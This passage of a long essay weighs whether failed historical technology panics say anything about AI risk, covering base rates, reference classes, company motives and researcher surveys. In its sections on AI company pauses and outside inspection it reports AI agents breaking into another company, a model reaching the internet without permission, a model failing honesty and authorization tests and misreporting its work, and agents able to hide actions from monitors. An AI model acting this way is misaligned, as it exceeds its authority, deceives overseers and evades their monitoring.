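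How someone found the examples also matters. If someone looking for Russian advantages in the war with Ukraine reports that Russia has good tanks, we learn only that Russia has at least one advantage, which we could have guessed. We would learn slightly more from the same report if the person had picked an aspect of the war at random. The coffee example has the same weakness as the first report, because nobody picked it at random from all the things people have feared.

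Alexander is right about single cases, but a large and fairly collected record of false alarms would be some evidence.

### Scoring an old prediction

Counting failed predictions requires deciding which ones failed. algon33 thinks people do this carelessly, because they check whether ruin followed and not whether the feared thing happened. The critics of coffee houses were right about the rebels, but they tended to make the vaguer claim that coffee houses would destroy society, which was mostly wrong. Some losses are also easy to overlook. People sing together for entertainment less than they used to, and children seldom roam alone. Those who judge these warnings today grew up after the changes and don't miss what was lost, so they are likely to call the warnings false.

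algon33's own marking is too generous, though. By this standard even the alarm over the game Dungeons & Dragons, which some people saw as a gateway to the devil, was correct, because hardly anyone now blinks at a devil as the hero of a story. algon33 also says that television and the internet destroyed people's ability to read complex works, but offers no evidence for it. And a change can follow a new law or invention without resulting from it. Divorce became more common after governments made it easier, but governments made it easier partly because attitudes to marriage were already changing.

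Someone judging past warnings fairly would first ask whether the predicted change occurred and whether the technology caused it, then how bad it was and by whose standards. Thamus was right that writing would make people memorise less, but few of us mind. Preston's radio addicts don't seem to have suffered the harm she feared, by anyone's standards.

A warning about human extinction is much easier to judge right or wrong, because no later generation could get used to the outcome. Nearly all of algon33's examples concern lost skills, customs or morals, so they are a poor guide to how often predictions of mass death are right.

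### The cases an archive leaves out

Technologies fall into four groups, depending on whether people warned about them and whether they did harm. A collection such as Pessimists Archive gathers mainly warnings about technologies that did no harm. Even if every clipping in it is genuine, a reader can't work out from the clippings how large the other three groups are.

Suppose that 20 out of 100 new technologies prove seriously harmful. Suppose also that people are nervous about novelty, so they warn about 18 of the harmful ones, but also about 64 of the 80 harmless ones.

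| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People warned | 18 | 64 | 82 |
| Nobody warned | 2 | 16 | 18 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

Someone who searched old newspapers only for failed warnings could find 64 of them. A historian who looked up all 82 warnings would also find the 18 that were right, but 78% would still be false. About 22% of the technologies that people warned about are harmful, compared with 20% of technologies in general, so a warning barely changes the odds that a technology is harmful. This is because people raise the alarm over harmless technologies (80% of the time) almost as often as over harmful ones (90%).

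So near-universal alarm is weak evidence either way. Someone who worries about AI only because everybody else seems worried and someone who has calmed down after reading about the 64 failures should both put the chance of serious harm at about 20%, the figure for any new technology. That isn't very comforting, and the figure can't be worked out from the book.

The book would look much the same in a far more dangerous world, so readers could not use it to tell which world they lived in. If 50 of the 100 technologies were harmful and people were just as easily alarmed, there would still be 40 failed warnings, and 53% of the technologies people warned about would be harmful. If only 10 were harmful, there would be 72 failed warnings, and that share would be 11%.

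For the failed warnings to be evidence that AI is safe, people would have to warn about a larger share of harmless technologies than of harmful ones. If they had warned about only 10 of the 20 harmful technologies, for example, a warning would lower the chance of harm to about 14%. This is conceivable, since critics of early printing worried about Ovid and nobody seems to have foreseen the witch-hunting manuals. But someone would need to show that people generally worry about the wrong inventions, and a list of failed warnings can't show that.

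If people had instead warned about only 8 of the 80 harmless technologies, a warning would raise the chance of harm to 69%, and everyone ought to take it seriously. The history of media gives little reason to think that people are so selective.

### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

Health and environmental researchers have gone further than historians of media in checking whether alleged false alarms were really false. Critics of the precautionary principle, the idea that governments should act against a serious danger before they have proof of it, often say it would lead to a great many rules against risks that don't exist. *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007) tested this objection on 88 cases that people had described as needless regulation. The researchers checked the scientific literature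 on each case and accepted only four as false positives.

Their definition was strict. Regulators must have acted on a suspected risk, and later evidence must have given "high confidence", meaning at least 67%, that the activity didn't pose it. Two of the three returned to the cases in a report for the European Environment Agency. There, Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, listed their verdict on each one:

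| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain |
| "The jury is still out" | 32 | Mobile phones |
| Unregulated alarm | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| Too narrow a definition of risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Risk-risk trade-off | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False positive | 4 | Saccharin |

An unregulated alarm is one that no government acted on. "Too narrow a definition" means that the person calling the fear groundless considered only one danger and overlooked others, such as radioactive waste from nuclear power. In a trade-off, removing one risk would create another. Nitrites, for example, can form chemicals that cause cancer, but they also prevent botulism, a rare and often fatal kind of food poisoning. In 1978 American regulators therefore made producers use less nitrite and add a vitamin C compound, rather than banning nitrite.

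Besides saccharin, the genuine false positives were restrictions on irradiating food, extra planting of corn in 1971 to offset a crop disease that did much less damage than officials expected, and a mass vaccination against swine flu. In early 1976, twelve soldiers fell ill with the flu at Fort Dix in New Jersey, and one of them died. The virus resembled the one that had killed 40 to 50 million people in 1918 and 1919, so President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country. About 40 million Americans got the vaccine, some people died as a result of the programme, and the epidemic never came. Hansen and Tickner still aren't sure it was an overreaction, given what scientists knew and how many people might have died. A false alarm isn't always a panic, because a precaution can be reasonable even if the danger never arrives.

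The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox did not believe that only four of the 88 cases were false positives. In *Regulatory False Positives*, Cox (2007) argued that the criteria were so loose that they could classify even a nonexistent risk as real. He objected, for example, that the researchers had treated regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as facts, accepted ambiguous statistical associations as proof of cause, and counted the fear of dioxin as justified partly because of an assumption about how much contaminated soil children swallow. He thought this might explain why they had found so few false positives.

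The full list gives Cox some support. It counts the flavouring monosodium glutamate as a real risk, although American food regulators class it as generally safe. Hansen and colleagues published a reply to him, and the later chapter concedes that other researchers might sort some cases differently. But critics of regulation had listed air pollution, global warming and the link between second-hand smoke and lung cancer as imaginary dangers, and a reader can see that this was wrong without relying on any doubtful criteria.

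More than a quarter of the 88 cases appear in a single source, the American Council on Science and Health's *A Review of the Greatest Unfounded Health Scares of Recent Times*. A compiler who sets out to find unfounded scares will tend to misclassify some well-founded ones as unfounded.

We can't use the study to estimate what share of all warnings are false, because it started with cases that somebody had already called mistakes. It also doesn't show that false alarms are rare compared with neglected dangers, since the researchers never counted both in a comparable way. They suggest that they found so few false alarms partly because regulators usually demand strong evidence before they act, so weak alarms seldom lead to rules. Alarms in newspapers don't have to meet any such standard, so the result is a poor guide to them.

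Applying the method to media would produce odd results. No government banned radio thrillers, so the alarm over them would be "unregulated" and would not count as a false positive, however wrong it was. The MMR scare is excluded for the same reason, though large studies found no link between the vaccine and autism. American comics publishers adopted their code themselves, so it wouldn't count as regulation. It is also hard to reach "high confidence" that a medium is harmless. Researchers can feed saccharin to rats, but they can't raise one group of children with novels and another without. Many media would therefore be classed as undecided, as social media surely would be today.

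### Choosing which past cases to count

A list of controversies is a fairer starting sample than a list of mistakes. In *True Warnings and False Alarms*, Mazur examined 31 public disputes about technology and health from 1948 to 1971. An earlier researcher had chosen them in the 1970s because they were controversial, before anyone could know how many of the warnings would prove correct. Resources' review, also called *True Warnings and False Alarms*, reports that after a generation of further research, Mazur judged 18 of the warnings (58%) valid and 13 mistaken. That result is very different from the impression the coffee argument gives.

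Mazur also looked for signs that could have separated the true warnings from the false ones at the time. Warnings that journalists or campaigners had hyped were neither more nor less likely to be valid than others. Warnings from ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution were right more often than those from government officials or advocacy groups, and isolated warnings were right more often than those that arrived amid other scares. These are only tendencies, and Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* (1962), which warned about pesticides such as DDT, was an exception to both. Carson was writing as a journalist and citizen, for readers whom other scares had already alarmed.

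Thirty-one cases are too few for precise odds, and they exclude warnings that never became controversial. A bigger problem is that AI may not belong with these cases at all. The answer depends heavily on the reference class, the set of past cases with which AI is compared. If AI belongs with novels and radio serials, most predictions of general ruin failed. If it belongs with pesticides and food additives, Mazur's 58% is a better starting point. Weapons are a third possibility, and warnings about them have sometimes been accurate. In 1939 Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt that one atom bomb might destroy a whole port, and in 1945 two atom bombs destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

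*AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) describes several sceptics who expect AI to repeat familiar patterns of innovation, and suggests that nuclear war and other catastrophic risks offer more useful lessons. It also records the objection that nuclear deterrence depends on being able to hurt the other side, whereas an AI disaster would also destroy whoever caused it. That is a good reason not to copy nuclear strategy, but it doesn't show that the panic over novels is a better comparison.

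No choice of reference class is neutral, but some are easier to defend. A reference class should resemble the new case in whatever would cause the harm. Other media are a sensible comparison for the fear that a chatbot will make a lonely teenager unhappier, since the supposed harm also comes from what a person reads, hears or watches. Power looms are more relevant than comic books to the fear that AI will put translators out of work. Anyone who uses the same class for every fear about AI will probably misjudge most of them.

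There may be no suitable reference class for loss of control over a very capable AI. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) observes that people who estimate this risk lack the historical data other risk assessors use, so they rely on theory and personal judgment. There is no standard method for producing these estimates, and they deserve much less trust than the death rate from a disease. But a lack of data isn't evidence of safety, and governments and companies still have to decide what to do.

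*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) makes this point with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. The engineer Roger Boisjoly and his colleagues had warned that rubber seals in the booster rockets might fail in the cold. They had no large set of trials to draw on either. The essay argues that when a decision can't wait, people have to use rough and contested probabilities, because doing nothing is also a choice. It distinguishes this from "Pascal's mugging", in which somebody uses the threat of an enormous loss to make others act on a minute probability. The probabilities that researchers give for an AI disaster are far from minute, though they may not be reliable.

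### Harms that the warnings prevented

People sometimes prevent a predicted disaster because they believed the prediction. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that gases used in spray cans and refrigerators would damage the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet light. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the layer over Antarctica, and two years later governments agreed to cut production of the gases. The layer is now slowly recovering. Someone who knew only the prediction and today's skin cancer figures might conclude that the chemists had been hysterical. One of the books behind the 88 cases treated ozone destruction as a false alarm.

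Cases like this belong in a different part of the table. Suppose that 10 of the 64 apparently harmless technologies in the invented example were harmless only because people heeded the warnings. Without action, 28 of the 82 technologies people warned about would have done harm, or 34% instead of 22%. A historian who recorded only what happened would therefore underestimate how often the warnings were right, especially in the societies that responded best.

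But anyone whose warning doesn't come true can claim that the warning prevented the harm. To believe this, we need evidence that the harm was coming and that people did something that could have stopped it. The ozone warnings meet this test, since scientists measured the damage and then measured the gases declining after the Montreal Protocol. The claim clearly fails for radio thrillers, because children kept listening to them.

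The Y2K problem is harder to judge, because the date errors were real defects and programmers fixed a great deal of faulty software before 2000. Critics of the spending pointed out that countries that prepared late, such as Italy, had few serious failures. Defenders answered that these countries depended less on old software and could use programs that others had already repaired. Critics and defenders could both be right, in which case the warning was right about the defect but exaggerated the collapse it would cause.

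### What survivors can't have seen

The record also can't include a warning of human extinction that came true, because nobody would have been left to write it down. This gap matters only for the most extreme fears. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) calculates how much it could distort estimates of the risk of natural disasters such as asteroid impacts and enormous volcanic eruptions.

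Suppose a catastrophe strikes 50 of 100 planets like Earth, and intelligent inhabitants survive on only 5 of those 50. That leaves 55 planets with inhabitants who can study the past, and only 5 of them, or about 9%, have the catastrophe in their history. Inhabitants who took 9% as the chance of such a disaster would underestimate it by a factor of 5.5, because the true chance was 50%. The deadlier the catastrophe, the larger the error. If nobody survived on any planet it struck, none of the remaining planets would have it in their history, however likely it had been.

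*The Anti-Preparedness Paradox*, a blog post, adds that neglecting a danger can look wise for the same reason. It imagines one civilisation that watches for asteroids and deflects them, so it knows that they are coming, and another that does nothing. If no asteroid hits the second civilisation, it concludes that it was right to save the money. If one does, nobody survives to recognise the mistake.

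Philosophers disagree about whether this is a bias. Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that it isn't. One argument along these lines is that survival is itself some evidence of safety. Suppose you don't know whether your planet is one of the 100 above or one of another 100 that no catastrophe ever strikes. Being alive makes the safe group more likely, because it has 100 inhabited planets and the other has 55. This lowers the estimate of danger, while allowing for the missing disasters raises it, and the two effects may cancel.

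The dispute matters more for asteroids than for AI. Earth has been exposed to asteroids for billions of years, so its survival might be evidence about the risk they pose. People have never lived alongside a superintelligent machine, so their survival so far does not show that they can survive one. Even for asteroids, astronomers can avoid the problem by counting the ones still in orbit instead of relying on the craters that survivors happen to find. Researchers can similarly examine AI systems directly.

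None of this excuses failed predictions of lesser disasters. A ruined generation, mass unemployment or even a war that killed a billion people would leave plenty of witnesses, so we would know if it had happened by the predicted date.

### Nine harmless cases

Suppose, despite these difficulties, that all nine technology panics on Dossier's list were false alarms. How confident could we be that the tenth is one too?

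In the eighteenth century, the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out a rule for such questions. The chance that the next case is harmful is the number of harmful cases so far plus one, divided by the total number of cases plus two. With no harmful cases out of nine, the rule puts the chance at 1 in 11, or about 9%. It works as if we had seen two more cases, one harmful and one harmless, which keeps us from concluding after a few harmless cases that the danger is zero.

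Nine harmless cases are weak evidence that new media are rarely harmful. If one technology in five were harmful, there would still be a 13% chance of seeing nine harmless ones in a row, and if the rate were 28%, the chance would still be about one in twenty. Bringing Laplace's figure down to 1 in 100 would take 98 harmless cases and no harmful ones, which is more mass media than have been invented. Changing a single verdict also makes a large difference. If we count radio as harmful because of Rwanda, the estimated chance that the next medium will be harmful doubles to 2 in 11, or 18%.

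The rule depends on assumptions that hardly fit the history of media. It assumes that every case, including the new one, has the same underlying chance of harm, like tosses of one bent coin. It also assumes that the cases are independent of one another once we know that chance, but radio prepared the way for television. Finally, it assumes that before we look at any cases, we consider every rate of harm from 0 to 100% equally likely.

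The result depends heavily on that last assumption, which amounts to starting with a 50% chance that a new medium is harmful. The nine cases then lower this to 9%. Someone who started out thinking that only about 1 in 100 media are harmful could end up at about 1 in 109 after the same nine cases. This optimist has learned almost nothing from the record and was already confident for some other reason, which is what the argument should be about.

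A count of past successes can miss a change in conditions, as the loss of *Challenger* shows. The shuttle fleet had flown 24 times without losing a crew, so Laplace's rule would have put the chance of disaster on the next flight at 1 in 26. That was a decent rough guess, since NASA eventually lost two shuttles in 135 flights, and it was much better than the 1 in 100,000 that some managers believed. But none of the 24 earlier launches had taken place in such cold weather. Boisjoly knew this, and he based his warning on how cold affects the shuttle's rubber seals, so no number of successful launches in warmer weather could refute it.

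Laplace understood this limit. He used his rule to calculate the odds that the sun would rise tomorrow from the number of days it was known to have risen, but he added that anyone who understood why the sun rises could be far more confident.

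## Who is raising the alarm about AI

Most of the alarm over earlier media came from clergy, doctors, teachers and parents. Filippo de Strata was a friar, Mary Preston a pediatrician and Fredric Wertham a psychiatrist, and none of them had helped to invent what they warned about. With AI, many of the loudest warnings come from scientists who developed it and executives who sell it. Some listeners find this frightening because people rarely criticize their own work, while others suspect that the warnings are meant to help sell the product.

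### Inventors who had second thoughts

A few inventors of earlier media did turn against them. In 1946 Lee de Forest, whose vacuum tube had helped make radio possible, asked American broadcasters what they had done with his "child," radio broadcasting. But he was complaining about advertising and boogie-woogie, and he blamed the broadcasters for both.

In 1966 the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum published ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist, mostly by turning people's statements into questions. He was dismayed that people confided in it so readily, and he spent much of the rest of his career criticising how people used computers. Sean Parker, Facebook's first president, said in 2017 that the site's creators had knowingly exploited a weakness in human psychology, though he had long since left the company and made his fortune.

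Scientists have sometimes warned much earlier. Leo Szilard assigned his patent on the nuclear chain reaction to the British Admiralty to keep it secret, and in early 1939 he urged other physicists not to publish their results. Later that year he helped draft Einstein's letter to Roosevelt, which encouraged the Americans to start work on a bomb. He joined the project because he feared that Germany would build one first. In July 1945 he and about 70 colleagues petitioned the president not to use the bomb on Japan without first announcing detailed terms of surrender. The heads of AI companies reason much as Szilard did in 1939 when they say that somebody less careful will build the technology if they don't.

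In 1974 Paul Berg and ten other scientists asked fellow molecular biologists everywhere to put off certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, because the experiments might create a dangerous microbe. Researchers largely complied. The following February about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work under safety rules. The authorities relaxed the rules over the following years as the feared outbreaks did not occur. James Watson later regretted signing the 1974 appeal.

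Insiders have issued warnings before, and their record is mixed. Precedents are much harder to find for a chief executive who says his product's successors might kill everyone while raising money to build them.

### A panic led from the top

In *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* (2026), the AI researcher Sasha Luccioni and the philosopher Travis LaCroix make the companies' part in the alarm central to their argument. They start with the term "AI", which they argue has no single referent and can mean a mathematical method, a chatbot, a network of data centres or a superintelligence that doesn't exist. Researchers have no agreed test for what counts as AI, and the things people call AI may have little in common besides history and marketing. John McCarthy and his colleagues adopted the term in the 1950s partly to attract grants and partly to distance themselves from Norbert Wiener's cybernetics.

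Yet the term "AI" impresses people, because it suggests that a program thinks and acts for itself. It also lets speakers switch between meanings without noticing. Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said in 2026 that the world would burn a lot more fossil fuel for a few years, but that anyone who wants a sustainable future should "lean into AI". Luccioni and LaCroix reply that the programs most useful to climate scientists are mostly small ones that make predictions, while the new data centres are mainly for large language models.

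They compare the alarm with Cohen's model of a moral panic, in which editors, bishops and politicians denounce a group of outsiders. They argue that AI reverses this pattern, because the people leading the alarm are the executives, chief scientists and investors of the biggest AI companies, and its target is an imaginary, superhuman version of the companies' own software. Warning that a product could destroy civilisation advertises its power. The same executives ask for capital, subsidised energy and looser environmental oversight to build faster than China.

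Luccioni and LaCroix also think the alarm draws attention away from strained power grids, exploited workers and the taking of other people's writing and art. They cite Amy Hasinoff's book *Sexting Panic* as evidence that this has happened before, when fears about teenagers' sexual text messages overshadowed questions of privacy and consent. Talk of rogue agents can also shift blame. Luccioni and LaCroix write that when OpenAI's agents broke into the company Hugging Face, OpenAI's own security failures came to look like unpredictable quirks of the software. They think even protesters help the companies by carrying pictures of killer robots, because the pictures present AI as a single powerful being.

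Luccioni and LaCroix's advice to name the particular system is sound and would improve many arguments about AI. But a danger can be specific even when the word "AI" is vague, just as benzene causes cancer even though people use the word "chemicals" loosely. Luccioni and LaCroix also claim that laws governing "AI" in general must fail, though they approve of narrower ones, such as a Colorado law on discrimination by hiring software.

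Their use of "moral panic" raises the old problem of how to show disproportion, because they call the catastrophic risks speculative but don't show how large or small those risks are. They also acknowledge that some of the field's most revered researchers, and thousands of people who signed open letters, have issued the same warnings, which is hard to reconcile with their claim that company leaders are the main source.

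### Criti-hype

Lee Vinsel, a historian of technology, made a related complaint before ChatGPT appeared. In *You're Doing It Wrong* (2021), he welcomed most of the new writing about technology's problems but objected to "criti-hype", his term for criticism that accepts a company's boasts but presents them as frightening instead of wonderful. Belshaw, in *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug*, connects the idea with the writer Cory Doctorow's jokes about Mark Zuckerberg's "mind-control ray". Critics who say that Meta can make people buy anything are repeating what Meta would like its investors to believe.

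Vinsel used "criti-hype" mainly to accuse academics and journalists of being gullible. According to NEPC's *Start Where the Pain Is*, he complained in a 2024 essay that they prefer to study hyped inventions that few people use yet, rather than technologies that are hurting people now. By 2026 some writers were using the word differently. Jones (2026), in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, defines criti-hype as "hyperbolic self-criticism" that promotes the power of technology. Accusing a company of cunning requires different evidence from accusing its critics of gullibility, because critics can fall for a company's boasts without anybody at the company lying.

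### Does fear sell AI?

Writers differ in how confidently they describe warnings of extinction from AI as marketing. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, says only that such warnings can double as advertising. Marx (2026), in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, thinks AI companies tell these stories to get into the news and impress investors. Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) argues that insiders who warn of extinction are really saying that their work matters more than anything else and deserves unprecedented investment.

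The warnings have not scared investors away. In October 2026 Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public and told prospective buyers that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports that the company raised $81.3 billion the following month, a record for a first sale of shares. Mint's *Anthropic shares soar 21% in blockbuster debut* adds that a private sale to Nvidia, Microsoft and others brought the total to $107.3 billion.

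But Anthropic's revenue growth gave investors a more ordinary reason to buy. *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026) reports that the company's revenue for the first nine months of the year was $33.2 billion, up from $2.5 billion a year earlier. Nobody can tell from the sale whether the talk of extinction attracted buyers or they ignored it.

The risk section of the filing is weak evidence either way, because American law requires companies to disclose what could go wrong, and long lists are common. Anthropic's was exceptionally long. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, puts it at 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 for Meta's. But the risk section from Quantinuum, a quantum computing company whose machines few people consider a threat to humanity, ran to 50,400 words.

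Fear seems to have played a clearer part in the founders' letter to shareholders. They wrote that they had started Anthropic largely to help the world gain AI's benefits and avoid its dangers. Mint's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* notes that the company presented the share sale as a step towards reducing those dangers. An investor who accepts this can feel that buying the shares makes the world safer.

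The companies may also hope to shape regulation. In 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, proposed to the US Senate that a new agency license the most powerful models. Large companies could cope with licensing more easily than small ones. The next year OpenAI opposed a California bill that would have required developers of the largest models to guard against catastrophes. An essay on The Wire asks "why Dr Frankenstein is holding the pitchfork" and suggests that warning about a hypothetical threat costs a company much less than repairing the harm it already does. OpenAI's record on these two proposals fits that suspicion fairly well.

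The marketing explanation is less convincing for people who have little or nothing to sell. Wiener gave his warning in 1959. The philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014, the year before OpenAI existed. Hinton left Google to speak freely. Altman himself wrote in early 2015, months before he co-founded OpenAI, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. The fear therefore came before the product, although an honest belief can later become useful to the person who holds it.

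Some employees have also risked money. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, and he expected to lose shares that made up most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later let him keep them. That June, 13 current and former employees of AI companies published a letter asking for the right to warn the public about risks. Several of them signed anonymously, which makes it less likely that the letter was meant as advertising.

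In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, and NDTV reported that he left before his shares had vested. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* questions why a junior researcher's departure caused such an uproar when his claims were not new. It criticises journalists for hardly asking what he and his colleagues knew, and for assuming that the people who make a technology understand its future best. The linguist Emily Bender says in the same article that the press treats industry insiders as experts whether they are optimists or pessimists, and confines critics to a "sceptics box". She has a point, since knowing how to train a chatbot doesn't make anyone good at predicting what will happen to humanity.

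### What the pauses cost

A company that merely used fear as advertising would have little reason to stop work, but OpenAI did so several times in 2026. In August, after the break-in at Hugging Face, it published *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* and paused part of its training for two weeks. In September it stopped training its most capable models because one of them had got onto the internet without permission. Later that month it cancelled the October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the tests the model failed included tests of honesty.

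OpenAI's September pause was short. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that training restarted on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had argued in a 12 September essay that slowing down by even "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the danger.

The cancelled release probably cost more. OpenAI released a replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, nearly two months after it cancelled the earlier version, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). Customers were spending quickly in the meantime, and Anthropic's annualised revenue grew by $10 billion in October alone. OpenAI also postponed its own share sale until 2027, though Bloomberg doesn't connect this with the cancelled model.

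Still, OpenAI had commercial reasons to hold the model back. It said that GPT-6.1 wasn't good enough at "staying within scope and authorization", or at telling users what work it had done. Either flaw would be serious for a business that gives software access to its accounts. The company was also reviewing its agents' past behaviour, and by late October it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Fear of lawsuits and lost customers, rather than fear of extinction, could explain much of its caution.

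The pauses also did not change the company's direction. *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026), from the Russian-language technology site InfoCity, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model OpenAI has released to the public with a "high" rating for its ability to speed up AI development. Critics are right that the companies warn about AI and keep building it.

OpenAI's decisions suggest that it takes some dangers seriously enough to lose a few weeks and some sales, but they don't show that it would give up a year. Anthropic has now promised to do so if necessary. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports that, on the day the company's shares began trading, Amodei said it would take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems were safe, and that it would not bend to business pressure. Shareholders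 will test that promise if a rival ever gets well ahead.

### Does talk of extinction crowd out other worries?

In 2023 the editors of *Nature* told people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big Bang, Low Bar* was written partly as a reply. Scholars had expressed the same concern as *Nature* before ChatGPT. One expert interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* said that vivid stories about superintelligence are easy to talk about, but that this doesn't make superintelligence the greatest risk.

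In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this idea in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines about AI as a threat to human existence. Others read about present harms such as bias and misinformation, others read about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. Everyone then rated various dangers.

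The headlines about extinction made people more worried about extinction, but not consistently less worried about anything else. In the first experiment, they raised people's estimates of AI's capacity to cause present harms by 0.18 points on a five-point scale. In the second, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This was the only result that looked like distraction, and it fell just short of statistical significance after a correction for the number of tests. The third experiment, the largest, found no such drop, and its participants thought present harms more likely than existential ones whichever headlines they had read.

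*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on LessWrong, concludes that the claim of distraction "simply is not true". That goes too far, because the experiments measured how people felt just after reading a few headlines, not how newspapers divide their space, foundations their money or legislators their time. A person can worry about two things at once more easily than a committee can find time for both. Hoes was more careful in a statement from the University of Zurich, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

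If the companies meant talk of extinction to distract the public, it doesn't seem to work very well. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that such warnings have failed to mobilise people for long, and that concern rises more when the message is about jobs, relationships or mental health. Several of them work for groups that want to mobilise the public, so they have a practical reason to know which messages work. Luccioni and LaCroix describe large protests against data centres and official halts to their construction in several places. These happened while the warnings of extinction were at their loudest.

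### What researchers think

Surveys of AI researchers can help test the claim that executives invented the fear, because most of the researchers who respond don't run AI companies. Hoes and Gilardi cite a survey in which the median machine learning researcher estimated a 5% chance of an outcome such as human extinction if AI reached human-level intelligence.

A larger survey by Katja Grace and her colleagues in late 2023 received answers from 2,778 people who had published in leading AI journals or conferences. Depending on the wording of the question, between 38% and 51% of them gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. About two thirds thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of this group still gave at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome. Only about 15% of the researchers contacted replied, and those who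 were worried may have been more likely to answer.

These figures refute the claim that only salesmen fear extinction, but they are much less useful as estimates of the danger. When estimates within a field range from near zero to well over 10%, many of them must be badly wrong. People who understand neural networks disagree about the risk. Evan Hubinger, who studies alignment at Anthropic, puts the chance of extinction above 10% within a decade, and Hinton called this "not unreasonable", while LeCun thinks such fears are absurd.

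Language models' estimates of existential risk from AI vary far less than people's. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked 241 models from 33 developers a question from one of the biggest surveys of researchers. The median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. The developers train their models on much the same human writing, so these aren't 241 independent opinions, and the answers could reflect what people publish about AI, including the companies' warnings.

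### What a motive can settle

A speaker's motive affects how much we should trust what he says. If an executive would warn of extinction whether or not the danger was real, his warning is almost no evidence of danger. Somebody who gives up money to say the same thing is more believable, but the sacrifice only proves that he believes it. In 1844, for example, some followers of the American preacher William Miller left their crops in the fields because they mistakenly believed Christ would return that autumn.

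A claim can also be true even if the person making it has a motive for making it. A company that advertises that its explosive will bring down a building may be right. If we ignored everyone with a stake in AI, we would have to ignore Andreessen and LeCun as well as Altman and Amodei.

Outside inspection reduces the need to trust any of them. In October 2026, the research groups METR and Redwood Research reported several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that its agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the company's monitors. OpenAI said it had fixed every weakness that affected the safeguards on its working systems, but METR and Redwood said they had not verified the fixes.

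## Chatbots, children and thinking: evidence on the fears most like the old ones

Researchers can test how chatbots affect their users by running experiments, so nobody has to rely on an AI executive's word. The most familiar fears are that people will stop thinking for themselves, that they will prefer a machine's company to other people's, and that chatbots will talk them into things. The evidence on all three is already better than Preston's on radio or Wertham's on comics, mainly because researchers can now decide at random who uses a chatbot. But most trials last a few weeks at most, and they are least informative about the rare disasters that frighten parents most.

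### From search engines to chatbots

Thamus's complaint that people would stop using their memories came up again with search engines. In 2011 the psychologist Betsy Sparrow and two colleagues published four experiments on the question in *Science*. In one, people typed trivia into a computer, and those who expected the computer to save it remembered less than those who expected it to be erased. In another, people remembered where the computer had stored a fact better than they remembered the fact itself.

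The work became famous, with nearly 1,300 citations by October 2020 and a mention in a European Union publication on harmful internet use, but other researchers have had mixed results repeating it. In one of the original experiments, people who had just faced hard questions were slower to name the colour of words such as "Google", as if they were already thinking of looking up the answers. A later attempt to repeat this was published as *No conclusive evidence that difficult general knowledge questions cause a "Google Stroop effect"*, and a large replication project had also failed to find the effect in 2018. Schooler and Storm (2021) reproduced the memory result, but only when they first showed people that the computer saved things reliably.

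Simpler experiments on cognitive offloading have given more consistent results. In *Consequences of cognitive offloading*, people copied a pattern and could rely on the original instead of their memory. Those who relied on it more finished faster but later remembered less of the pattern. Knowing that a memory test was coming seemed to help, though those results were more mixed. *Get the unbalance right*, a later article, reports that people usually offload more than they need to, and offload more if they have previously been free to do so.

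People remember less of what they hand over to a device. That doesn't mean their memories get worse in general, and someone who forgets a phone number because it's saved in their phone hasn't lost much. People have more to lose with chatbots, because they can hand over reasoning as well as facts.

### Essays, fractions and exams

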